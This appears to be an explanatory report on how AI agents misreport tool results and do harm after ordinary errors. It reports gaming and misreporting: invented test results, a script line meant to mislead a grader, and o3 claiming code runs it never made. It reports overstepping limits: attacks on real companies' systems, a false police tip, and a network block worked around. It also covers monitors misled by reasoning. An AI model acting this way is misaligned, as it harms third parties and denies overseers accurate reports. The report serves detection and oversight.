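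Bauer and colleagues also trained better oracles, which still hallucinated frequently. Repeated sampling helped when an oracle had to name a secret word. Single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time, while answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed were right 94.3 per cent of the time, but only 19.4 per cent of cases met that threshold. Anthropic quotes two descriptions of the 491 case but does not say how often repeated samples mentioned deception.

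The autoencoder features and the oracle gave similar evidence about what the model represented after its reply. The autoencoder is less likely to produce a made-up result, because it performs a simple calculation on the activation and doesn't write prose. But a person still has to interpret the features, and the features, like the oracle, could be responding to the mismatch in the text.

A useful control would keep the reported "491" fixed and vary what came before it. The tool would return 491 in the first run and 492 in the second. In the third, it would return 492, but a different speaker would report 491. Stronger deception features in the second run than in the third would suggest that the model represented the false report as its own act and was not just reacting to the mismatch.

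### Was there no plan beforehand?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also infer from timing that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. Their tool's output mentioned deception and incorrectness at the misreported answer but not at the tokens before it. Their inference fits the attribution graph, and an intention to lie would presumably have to come before the lie.

But the absence of a theme from the descriptions is weak evidence that the model did not represent it. In one test from the same paper, Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, and in some replies it wrote that it suspected a test. The tool's descriptions did not mention this suspicion, even at tokens right next to those remarks.

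The choice of layer also matters. In an experiment on a smaller Claude model with a hidden objective, a tool trained on a layer just before the middle picked up terms related to that objective, but tools trained two thirds of the way through did not. Anthropic's tool for Opus 4.6 also read a layer two thirds of the way through, so it could have missed a plan that was visible only in earlier layers. The attribution graph is better evidence against a plan because it gives a cause for the number and doesn't depend on the tool's failure to find a plan.

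### One episode, studied by the developer

Anthropic describes a pattern of misreported results but shows the attribution graph for just one episode. It doesn't say how often the pattern occurred or whether other episodes had the same cause. An arithmetic problem that the model can solve without the tool is especially likely to produce a competing answer. When a tool returns an account balance or the state of a port, the model may expect a particular result but can't calculate it.

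Anthropic also trained the model and built the tools that examined it, and outsiders without access to the model's internal activations cannot repeat the analysis. They can repeat the method on other models, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions of the tool for several open models. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the system card, objects to a different form of self-evaluation, in which Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated Opus 4.6 and then dismissed the risk because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals. Anthropic's account does not connect that debugging to the 491 case.

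A developer has an interest in finding a harmless explanation. Anthropic did find a harmless cause, but it also published the less flattering finding that the model seemed to represent its own reply as deceptive. In at least one other investigation, the tool led researchers to something they could check. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the tool's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began. The researchers then found faulty training examples that paired translated English prompts with replies in the original language.

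### Related findings in other Claude models

Anthropic's researchers have also changed a model's activations to test an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the tool's description, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. The effect was fragile, and the set-up did not appear to work through the public interface. Still, a similar experiment could test whether the representation of deception in the 491 case affected what the model wrote next.

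A case from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, looks more deliberate. The task forbade macros, which are stored sequences of commands. The model used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its script. The tool's descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model wrote nothing of the kind. The false statement therefore had an apparent purpose, unlike the one in the 491 case. But the descriptions of that purpose come from the same tool and could partly be inferences from the script, since the script would look suspicious to any reader.

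Opus 4.6 also showed a behaviour that Anthropic calls answer thrashing. In one example, the model's written calculations kept giving 24, but it repeatedly stated the answer as 48. The researchers had suspected that it had memorised wrong answers to mathematical problems during training. If so, this was another case of two competing answers, one memorised and one calculated. A reader could see the conflict in the model's written reasoning without special tools.

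Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 suggests that some of this activity does not appear in written reasoning. In about 0.1 per cent of training episodes, the model wrote about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. Anthropic also read the model's activations in a sample of episodes and found signs of exploiting a grader in about 0.5 per cent. The two figures come from different methods, and the higher one includes cases that Anthropic considers harmless. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8 was its first model never to misreport flawed results in one of its tests. However, users of Claude Code soon reported that it was inventing output no tool had returned.

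## Harm that follows from an error

When an agent misreports a test result or the state of a port, the user who relies on the report is the most likely to be harmed. But agents also fill in forms, send messages and connect to other people's machines, so an error can also affect people who have nothing to do with the agent. In the cases below, the trouble started with a missing file, a gap in the instructions or a badly configured test, and the agents' next actions could easily look like snooping, lying to the police or breaking in.

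### Seven ordinary faults

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents everyday tasks and introduced one fault into each. Four faults affected the agent's computer: a file did not exist, a script needed a missing component, the agent had no permission to read a file, or only an administrator could open it. The other three affected the web: a page returned "not found", a page loaded without the requested details, or a server refused further requests because it had received too many. Nobody planted hostile instructions or asked for anything harmful.

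The main experiment covered four agent programs (OpenAI's Codex, Magentic-One, HAL Generalist Agent and Claw Code) and eight models. Six were OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and the other two were Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20. A small pilot also tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

Jha and colleagues use the term "accidental meltdown" for unsafe or harmful behaviour that follows a harmless error, with no adversary present. They list 13 kinds of behaviour in five groups:

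- searching or collecting material well beyond the task
- misrepresenting actions or results in the final report
- contacting outsiders without permission
- weakening or evading security controls
- seeking or disclosing private information

A language model classified the behaviour in each run and rated its severity. It found at least one behaviour of medium or high severity in 1,297 (64.9 per cent) of the 2,000 runs that encountered an error. Human experts checked 260 of the behaviours and agreed with the model's category for 96.5 per cent of them. In a sample of 150 runs, a second model agreed with the first on whether the run contained a meltdown in 82 per cent of cases.

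The 64.9 per cent figure includes plans and failed attempts as well as completed harm. With GPT-5, the agents attempted 74 to 98 per cent of the behaviours they had planned, depending on the program, and 58 to 85 per cent of those attempts succeeded.

The rate also depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. The missing web page accounted for more than half of the GPT-5 runs with an error. The missing component and the partly loaded page together produced only ten medium- or high-severity behaviours in 144 GPT-5 runs.

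One run had consequences outside the experiment. While the researchers were setting up, a GPT-5.2 agent failed to find a text file on an academic's website and widened its search until it had read every text file in that person's public code repositories. One file contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for instructions on making a biological weapon. The agent's OpenAI account was soon blocked, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security. Someone who saw only the account's traffic might have suspected that the user was interested in weapons, although the agent was looking for the missing file.

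### Runs with and without an error

The researchers also gave the agents the same tasks without the errors. In 406 successful runs of this kind, the classifier found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. The rate was 0.41 harmful steps per 1,000, compared with 66.8 in the runs with errors.

Since the researchers introduced the errors themselves, this is good evidence that the errors triggered the behaviour. The exact size of the difference is less certain because, of the error-free runs, the comparison included only those that succeeded.

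The link with exploration is weaker. Errors made runs two to three times as long, and among runs with an error, those with a meltdown were longer on average than those without. Jha and colleagues report this as a correlation. They did not vary the amount of exploration while keeping the error the same, so the result does not show that exploring causes unsafe acts. A longer run gives an agent more chances to do something unsafe, and a harder obstacle could cause both longer runs and unsafe acts. The two measures also overlap, since several of the 13 behaviours, such as searching unrelated folders, are forms of exploration.

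If exploration did cause the harm, an obvious remedy would be to stop an agent after a set number of steps, but a preliminary analysis suggested that a limit strict enough to prevent meltdowns would also make the agent much less useful.

### What the agents left out of their reports

The agents' final reports mentioned only 51 per cent of the medium- and high-severity behaviours. They omitted 41 per cent even of the behaviours the agents had carried out successfully, so failed plans don't explain the gap.

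An agent summarizing its work may innocently leave out steps that seem irrelevant to the result, but the user still doesn't learn about them. In the Claude Code pilot, an agent found a way around a network block and saved instructions for it in a memory file that later sessions would read. Its final answer mentioned the workaround but not the saved instructions, so the user had no reason to delete them.

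Some meltdowns were errors of the kinds already described. One agent requested a data file and received a web page from a search service, with a success code. It processed the page's source text as data and reported meaningless findings. This was a misread observation, because the page was real and its first line identified it as a web page. Codex produced 94 of the 110 false or unsupported claims in the GPT-5 runs, 80 of them after the "not found" error.

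In many of the other runs, the agent went wrong by carrying on even though it correctly understood that the file was missing or that it lacked permission.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the model's claim, "I recall seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The model had seen nobody, and according to PhillyVoice, the page didn't describe a suspect.

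In an automated test, Anthropic told a model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One of the pages concerned a murder and had a form for tips, so the model wrote a tip and submitted it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended action.

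According to PhillyVoice, Anthropic's reading of the test records is that the model wrote the tip as sample content and was not trying to mislead the police. The tip itself supports this reading. The model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank, so nobody could have replied, as one would expect if it was imitating the usual wording of a tip. The tip fits the description of plausible filler, but in this case it went to a police force as eyewitness evidence.

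The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms. Anat Lior, a law professor writing in PhillyVoice, argues that the model treated anything not on this list as acceptable, and that developers should tell agents what they may do as well as what they may not. A list of permitted actions would probably have prevented the tip. But the existing rule against submitting "anything destructive" could also have covered it, since most people would see the harm in inventing a witness to a murder.

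Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in its October report to "persistence", according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026). By this it means that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. The false tip doesn't fit that explanation well, because nothing had blocked the model. The explanation better fits another incident in the report, in which a research model was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, so the model submitted the form on the real website.

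Clubic's *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* adds two causes that Anthropic acknowledges. Training can accidentally reward a workaround, which the model then uses elsewhere, and in many cases the instructions were ambiguous or impossible to follow.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company notified the police on 7 October and met them the next day, according to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. PhillyVoice dates the notice to 8 October, perhaps because of that meeting. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic notified them, but they then found it in the website's records. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

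The tip did little damage because the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic had no control over the spam filter, and police officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, so a similar tip might get through another time. Anthropic warned that the same behaviours could cause far more damage as models become more powerful, according to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

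### Real companies in a simulated exercise

The harm was more serious in a set of security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that three of its models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had left the internet open.

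Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which this happened. Its July and September accounts show that the three models differed in what they took the real systems to be.

| Model | What it took the real systems for | Evidence to the contrary | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that belonged to the exercise | It recognised the company as real, and nobody had authorised the attack | Continued in all four runs |
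| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Many signs of real services, some of which it noticed | Continued until the session timed out |
| Internal research model | A replica of the internet containing other competitors' targets | Genuine security certificates, and later a real company's name | Stopped after recognising the company |

All three models treated real systems as part of the exercise at least some of the time, although they had evidence that those systems were not part of it. Opus 4.7 correctly believed that the company was real, but wrongly assumed that it was a permitted target because it was reachable from the exercise network and had almost the same name as the fictional company.

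Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. When security scanners began installing the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

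In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it was also blaming motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. On 9 September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said they believed.

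The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from its run, one at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the original model had clearly said so for only 1 per cent of its actions during the run. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. Part of the gap may not be bias, because the copies did not see the prompt that described the environment as a simulation. The people running the test had told the original model this, and it was reasonable for the model to give that some weight.

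A second experiment is harder to explain in this way. The researchers replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. In about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, the model acknowledged that the target might be real, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned the original plan only when the researchers added a statement that the host was on the public internet and not a replica, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

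The internal research model had at least tested whether its surroundings were real, though it drew the wrong conclusion. Anthropic initially took some comfort from the model's decision to stop. But when the researchers replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays, so the good outcome may have been luck.

### No harmful aim, but real damage

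Anthropic found no sign in any of these runs that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. The models were trying to complete the exercise, but Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user records and deleted an account, and Mythos 5 entered a security firm's live database. These actions did the companies as much harm as they would have if the models had intended it.

Anthropic calls Opus 4.7's conduct in the attack reckless. The model was pursuing the goal its operators had set, finding the flag, so the attack was not malicious in the sense used here. But it was not simply an honest error either, because the model knew that it was attacking a real company and hardly considered whether it had permission. In replays, evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how often the model acted against it. When the researchers added a notice to the company's system saying that access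 was not permitted, the share of replays in which it did so fell from about 69 to 23 per cent, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading.

A false belief is less of an excuse the more harm the error could cause. During one replay, the researchers asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target belonged to a real third party, and it answered 5 per cent. If that figure were accurate, one in 20 such runs would hit a real organisation. Most people would check before taking that risk with someone else's systems. When the researchers asked the model why it was proceeding, it lowered its estimate to between 1 and 2 per cent.

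An agent may also do harm because it has no way to stop. The internal research model went looking for other targets only once its assigned one had shut down automatically after 24 hours. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, an early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task. A fault in the harness kept it from quitting, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into an outside organisation's system and read one person's private information.

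Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with an added command for ending a task that it could no longer complete, and told the model that it would face no penalty for using the command. In every replay that started from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns. When the replays started from the later point where it was already debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40 per cent of them.

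## Why the errors are hard to find afterwards

Anthropic had the records of the false police tip from the day its model sent it, but didn't notice the tip for 72 days. Other errors were found within minutes, often because the result of the next step contradicted them. The table lists ten of the errors described so far, with the record that exposed each one.

| Error | Record that exposed it | Who held the record | Delay |
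|---|---|---|---|
| Invented flight price | The search result, when it arrived | The user | Until the search finished |
| Huber's first invented attack | A search for the hostile text | Huber, though the agent ran the search | About 2 minutes |
| Gemini CLI's missing folder | The contents of the disk | Gupta | Same session |
| Invented email | The inbox and a saved transcript | The user | Until the agent raised an alert |
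| Claude Code's missing tool calls | The raw session transcript | The user | Unknown |
| Clean report for BOND-1 | Defect records under the station's real name | The developer | During development |
| 491 reported for 492 | The tool's output in the transcript | Anthropic | Before the model's release |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash's invented results | Logs of executed calls | Gurram | Until he rescored stored runs |
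| False assumptions in coding runs | Error messages and a rebuilt workspace | Researchers, from public run records | About two years |
| False police tip | Records of the test | Anthropic | 72 days |

People tend to find an error quickly when something soon contradicts it, as the real fare contradicted the invented one. Nothing contradicted the police tip, because the website filed it as spam and no investigator read it. The table makes detection look easier than it is because it can include only errors that someone has found.

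### When only the provider can look

In all ten cases, the person who found the error could access the record that settled the question. Users of hosted assistants often can't. In April 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini had described a stranger's calendar and emails to a user. This looked like a leak of another customer's private data until Google checked its own records.

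The user could not have settled the question alone, because leaked emails and invented ones would look the same on the screen. Searching for the people named in the emails wouldn't help much, since an invented name often matches a real person's and a real person may leave no public trace. The useful evidence is a record of which accounts the assistant read from, which only the provider has.

As in the 491 case, the company that investigated stood to benefit from a harmless explanation, and outsiders can't repeat its check. But an independent auditor could inspect a record of data access, which is much simpler evidence than a model's activations.

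### Invented output has the form of real output

A language model that invents a weather report or a test summary tends to choose likely values. A temperature of 12°C for London or a message that all tests had passed would surprise nobody. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) argues that people easily catch chatbots' obvious mistakes but miss convincing ones, and that a tool that is usually right may lead its users to stop checking.

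Annotators can agree with each other and still miss invented results. The three annotators in Gurram's study gave the same verdict on 91 of 100 runs, which is excellent agreement by the usual standards, but they accepted eight invented results among the runs Gurram could check. All three made the same mistakes because they had read the same vague references and plausible answers.

A real result for the wrong thing can be just as hard to spot. When Gurram's harness secretly changed an argument, such as London to Manchester, and the altered call ran without an error, the substituted value appeared in only 22.1 per cent of the final answers. In the rest, a reader could not have found the switch by looking for the wrong city or patient number.

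### What the records leave out

The best way to catch a plausible invention is to compare it with the raw output, but many systems don't keep that output. For more than a third of the runs that Gurram rescored, only the final answer and a count of steps survived. To measure what this loses, he scored 1,040 fuller records with two methods. When he judged the answer alone, 49.4 per cent passed, but only 41.5 per cent passed when he also checked the calls and their effects.

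Exit status is easy to overlook because people rarely see it. The Unix command "test" can check whether a file exists, but it prints nothing and reports the result only through its exit status, which is 0 if the file exists and 1 if it doesn't. If a transcript stores the printed text without the status, the output is blank in both cases. When an agent then reports "the file exists", a reader can't tell from the transcript whether it read the status correctly, misread it or never received it.

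Other gaps come from the harness, which may cut a long output down to a preview or replace the history with a summary, as in cases described earlier. The person who later saves the transcript may not know that anything was removed.

### The state changes before anyone looks

Even a complete transcript may not show whether an agent's report was true, because what the report describes may have changed since. By the time somebody asks about port 12, a technician may have turned it back on, and the switch may have deleted its oldest log entries. An inspection would then find the port working, as the agent said, even if it was off when the agent reported on it.

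The agent can also unintentionally remove the evidence of its error. Suppose it reports that the tests pass before it has run them. Ten steps later it runs them for another reason, finds two failures and fixes the code. The final version passes every test, so someone who checks only that version will conclude that the first report was correct.

Shan and colleagues partly overcame this problem by rebuilding the workspace as it was just before each suspect call. Two annotators separately labelled the violated assumptions and agreed on 95.6 per cent of them. But software projects are unusually easy to rebuild, because the starting version and the edits both survive. A calendar, a network switch or a news site usually has no such history to replay.

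### A second run is a different run

An engineer who suspects a fault in ordinary software can run the program again with the same input, but this works less well with an agent. The agent's software normally picks each token partly at random, favouring those the model scores highly. After a single different token, the agent may choose a different command, receive a different reply and reach a different result.

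Developers can set the "temperature" to 0, which makes the software always take the most probable token. This reduces the variation without removing it. Gurram's scoring gave two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 different verdicts on about 15 per cent of tasks, even though his tools were simulated and mostly gave the same reply to the same request. Live data also changes between runs, so a search for the same flight a week later may correctly return a different price.

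Repeated runs can show how often an agent goes wrong in a given situation, but not what happened in one particular run. Anthropic's research model broke off its attack in the original run after recognising a real company, although it seldom did so quickly in replays. If an agent invents a test result in one replay out of ten, that is a reason to check the original result, but it doesn't prove that the agent invented it. Nor does a replay without errors prove that the original run had none.

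### Later steps make the error look confirmed

Once an agent writes an error into a file or database, the error becomes part of the evidence. Suppose a customer asks for delivery to warehouse 17 and the agent enters 71. The database accepts the entry and confirms that it has saved the record. When the agent later looks up the order, it correctly reads "71", books a lorry for warehouse 71 and tells the customer that it has confirmed the destination. The save message, the lookup and the booking are all real tool results that support the wrong number, but they all result from the same typing error.

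*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) studies this situation. It uses 320 saved states from agents that were two thirds of the way through a task and had already stored a wrong value. Software verified that each history contained the wrong action and a genuine message that the action had succeeded. It dropped one state because the agent had already corrected itself. Two other models each continued from the remaining 319 states, with four versions of each history, which gave 2,552 continuations.

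In the experiment, removing the mistake from the history made things worse while the wrong value was still in place, because the history was the only place where an agent could have seen how the value got there. An investigator has much the same problem once someone has tidied the log or the harness has summarised it. The wrong value then looks like any other stored value, and checking the agent's report against the database will confirm the report. The original agents had made the errors themselves, but every model that continued their work inherited another model's history, which is not how most agents work.

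False results can also lead to real actions. Claude Code reportedly pushed commits based on imagined results. Those commits carry dates and descriptions, so someone who reads the project's history later may think the agent had found a genuine fault.

An investigator needs to trace where each entry got its information. Ten entries that depend on the same reading provide no more support than the reading itself. Repeated errors can mislead for the same reason. Among the coding runs in which Shan and colleagues found any false assumption, failed runs averaged 5.3 calls that relied on false assumptions, and successful runs averaged 3.1.

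### How well readers of transcripts do

Few people have time to read long transcripts, so developers often give the job to another language model. Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *LiveMCPBench*. They gave agents 95 everyday tasks, such as summarising the news in a PDF file, and access to 527 tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, read the task, a list of key points, the agent's tool calls and its final answer, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. The researchers instructed it to fail any agent that took information from its own memory instead of from a tool.

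Mo and colleagues found hallucinations in 9 per cent of 814 tool calls by Claude Sonnet 4, and they call such errors relatively infrequent. The share of tasks affected could be higher, because an agent makes several calls per task.

Mo and colleagues identified 11 errors across the Claude models that resulted from hallucinated tool use, and their evaluator, DeepSeek-V3, caught eight of them. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 43 to 90 per cent. They conclude that the errors are unlikely to distort their results much, because hallucinated tool use led the evaluator and the human annotators to disagree in only 1.6 per cent of runs.

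In the same paper, however, the researchers sorted all the disagreements between evaluator and humans by cause, and the largest group, at 45 per cent, was "hallucinated completion". In these cases the agent wrongly assumed that it had finished or that it had information it lacked, and the evaluator accepted this. The published percentages fit 40 disagreements in 190 runs, which would put about 18 runs in this group, or more than 9 per cent of all runs. The category is broader than invented tool use, but either way the user is left with a failed task that the evaluator has approved.

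In one example, the agent created the required file without obtaining the information that belonged in it. The evaluator saw that the file existed and recorded a success. Mo and colleagues attribute this error to the length and complexity of the transcript. They also acknowledge that the method never inspects the final state of the environment, so nobody opened the file during scoring.

Using more evaluator models did not improve agreement with the human verdict. A vote among ten models on Claude Sonnet 4's runs matched it 77.9 per cent of the time, whereas DeepSeek-V3 alone matched it 81.1 per cent of the time. The researchers also replaced DeepSeek-V3 with Qwen2.5-72B and found almost the same share of hallucinated completions, 46.2 per cent. They take this as a sign that evaluators detect hallucinations consistently, but it could equally mean that both models miss the same ones.

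The human verdicts also came from reading the agents' runs. A fabrication that fooled both the humans and the evaluator, as some fooled Gurram's annotators, would not be among the 11 errors. Mo and colleagues suggest a better procedure, in which the evaluator splits the task into separate requirements and looks for evidence of each one in the raw tool output. This would probably catch the empty file, but only if the system kept that output.

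### Asking the agent

When the log is missing, investigators may ask the agent what it did. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies AI systems, did this while testing a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, and published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* in April 2025. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, so the testers knew without a log that any claim to have run code was false.

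The model made such claims often. In one conversation, it said that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, it gave a user a large number and claimed to have used a program to check that it was prime. When the user pointed out that it wasn't, the model blamed a copying error. Further questions produced more details about the imaginary work, which made the story more convincing but added no evidence. Transluce found similar claims from OpenAI's earlier reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and fewer from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

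Transluce offered several explanations, none of which it could test without access to OpenAI's training. All language models hallucinate to some extent. Training that rewards correct final answers may teach a model to guess, since admitting that it can't do the task earns no reward. Human raters may reward claims they can't check. A model may also go along with a user who assumes that it can run code. And if the model had a code tool in training but not in the test, it may have kept describing its work as though it still had the tool.

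The last explanation matters most for an investigator. A reasoning model writes a long private text before it answers, and OpenAI's system removed that text from the context before the next turn. When the user asked how the model had arrived at a number, the context contained the number but not the reasoning that had produced it, so even a truthful model would have had no record to check. The model could either reply that it didn't know or write a plausible account.

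Users also complained about the released version of o3. thezvi's *o3 Is a Lying Liar* collects some of these complaints, including one from a user who said that the model tried to slip fabricated information into his email drafts. Like the reports about Claude Code, these are individual accounts and don't give a rate. OpenAI's tests found that o3 gave false answers to 33 per cent of questions about public figures, more than twice the rate of o1, according to a New York Times article quoted in Price (2025). That test measures factual recall, so it supports the view that o3 was prone to invention but doesn't show how often the model claimed actions it had not taken.

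Some newer software, such as Codex, keeps more of the reasoning in the context, which should help a model answer a user's questions about an earlier step, but reasoning text is itself incomplete. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic gave models a hint to the answer and checked whether their reasoning mentioned the hint when they used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. When the hint came with a statement that the model had obtained it through unauthorised access, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models were not leaving it out to save space.

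*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues that this standard is too strict. It suggests treating the reasoning as a scratchpad for work the model can't do without writing out the steps, not as a full account of its thinking. On that view, a long plan to deceive someone would probably leave traces in the reasoning. But a made-up test result needs no planning, so clean reasoning is weak evidence that the agent ran the tests. A remark such as "the tool is unavailable, so I will estimate" is strong evidence that the result was made up, so investigators should look for such remarks.

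Researchers have also tried to make models more honest when questioned. In November 2025, Anthropic compared techniques on models that state things they believe to be false. Prompts that encourage honesty and further training on general examples against deception worked best. Anthropic described the ideal as a model that is truthful "to the best of its own knowledge". Such a model would be very useful against knowing misreports, but it would not help with the second agent in the port example, which believes its old reading, or with a model that has lost the record of its own work.

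An agent's confession can be as unreliable as its denial. Huber's agent and Gemini CLI confessed only after the user or the agent's own search had suggested that something was wrong. A model that tends to agree with its user may confess to an error it didn't make. A confession is useful for the details that someone can check elsewhere, such as a file name or the time of a command.

### When an error is undetectable

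An error is undetectable when every surviving record is equally compatible with a true report. "True report" here means that the tool returned what the agent said it returned, that the result was still current and that the agent read it correctly. Call this possibility $T$, call its opposite $F$, and let $R$ stand for everything that survives, including the agent's own statements. Bayes' rule gives

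$$\frac{P(F \mid R)}{P(T \mid R)} = \frac{P(R \mid F)}{P(R \mid T)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(T)}$$

The last fraction is the odds, before anyone examines the records, that a report of this kind is false. The fraction before it is how likely those records would be after a false report, divided by how likely they would be after a true one. If this second fraction equals 1, the records don't change the odds.

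Suppose that an agent invents one report in ten, and that an investigator finds no call in the harness log to match a particular report. If the log captures 99 calls out of 100, a true report would lack a matching call only 1 per cent of the time, whereas an invented report always would. The gap is therefore 100 times as likely if the report was invented, and the probability that the agent invented it rises from 10 to about 92 per cent. If the log captures only half of all calls, the gap is only twice as likely, and the probability rises to about 18 per cent. If the operator deletes every log after a day, an investigator who looks later will find no matching call for any report, so the probability stays at 10 per cent for each one and the investigator can't tell which were invented.

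The same holds if a log survives but somebody could have altered it, which is why some developers propose signed records of tool results.

In the extreme case, the only record left from the port example is the sentence "port 12 is up", and the port is working again by the time anyone checks. All four agents have then left the same evidence that an honest, careful agent would have left. A single entry in the switch's event log showing that the port was down when the agent answered would prove the report false, but it would not identify which of the four agents wrote it.

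## What evidence separates an error from a malicious act

A switch's log can prove that "port 12 is up" was false without showing why the agent wrote it. To find out, an investigator can split the inquiry into three questions:

1. Was the report false?
2. Did the agent have the true result when it wrote the report?
3. Did the falsehood serve an aim?

All four port-12 agents gave a false report. One skipped the status command and another relied on an old reading, so neither had the true result. A third had the true result but misread "administratively up, line protocol down", which shows that an agent can have a result in its context without understanding it. Only the fourth agent, which had damaged the port, had a reason to conceal the port's condition.

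The second question needs care when the report is about the agent's own work. An agent that claims the tests passed without running them has no test result to hide, but it may know that it is bluffing because its context contains no test run.

If the falsehood served an aim, the investigator still has to find out which one. An agent may lie to get its work accepted, or for a purpose its operators would reject.

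### What each kind of evidence can answer

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harness log | Whether a call ran and what the agent received | A gap in the log makes a real call look invented |
| Target-side record | Whether the report was false | The state may have changed before or after the record |
| Chain of thought | What the agent took to be true, and sometimes its aim | The text may leave out reasons or supply a convenient excuse |
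| Who benefits | Whether the falsehood could have served an aim | Most false reports of success help the agent, whatever caused them |
| Concealment | Whether the agent knew it had something to hide | Routine clean-up and short summaries also remove evidence |
| Repetition | Whether the falsehood has a stable cause | One software fault can produce the same falsehood in every run |
| Internal activity | What the model represented as it wrote | The activity may only reflect words in the context, and the tools that read it can invent |

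An agent's reasoning text deserves more weight when it incriminates the agent than when it excuses it. An agent that believes it has permission has little reason to write that it doesn't, but a dishonest agent might claim that its target is only a simulation, just as a mistaken one might.

Anthropic found that a monitor, a language model that looks for dangerous actions, can be misled by reasoning that describes real systems as simulated. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet this way during its attack. When the monitor reviewed the record of the attack, it flagged about 1 per cent of the actions if it could read this reasoning, and about 50 per cent if the researchers had removed it. But removing the reasoning does not always help. The monitor would probably have missed the attack by Anthropic's internal research model if that model had not written about the harm it was causing.

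Benefit and repetition are more informative together. Suppose an agent misreports 20 test runs. If it reports 20 failures as passes, it may be trying to get its work accepted, whereas it is hard to see what it would gain by reporting ten failures as passes and ten passes as failures. However, a model that fills gaps with the usual result would make the same one-sided errors, because most test runs pass. The false police tip brought its author no apparent benefit, which fits the view that it was filler.

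Concealment is usually stronger evidence of malice, since an agent has to suspect something is wrong before it can try to hide it. But an omission alone, like those in the final reports that Jha and colleagues studied, does not show that the agent suspected anything. Deleting a log after someone asks for it is harder to explain as an error.

An agent can also exceed its authority without hiding anything. In its June progress report, METR (2026) therefore rates incidents on two scales: how far the agent knowingly exceeded its permitted scope, and what it did to avoid detection or conceal evidence. Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company would score high only on the first scale, because Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of its four incidents.

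### Signed tool receipts

The first two questions often depend on a log that somebody could have edited. A signed receipt makes such editing detectable. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS, which works as follows:

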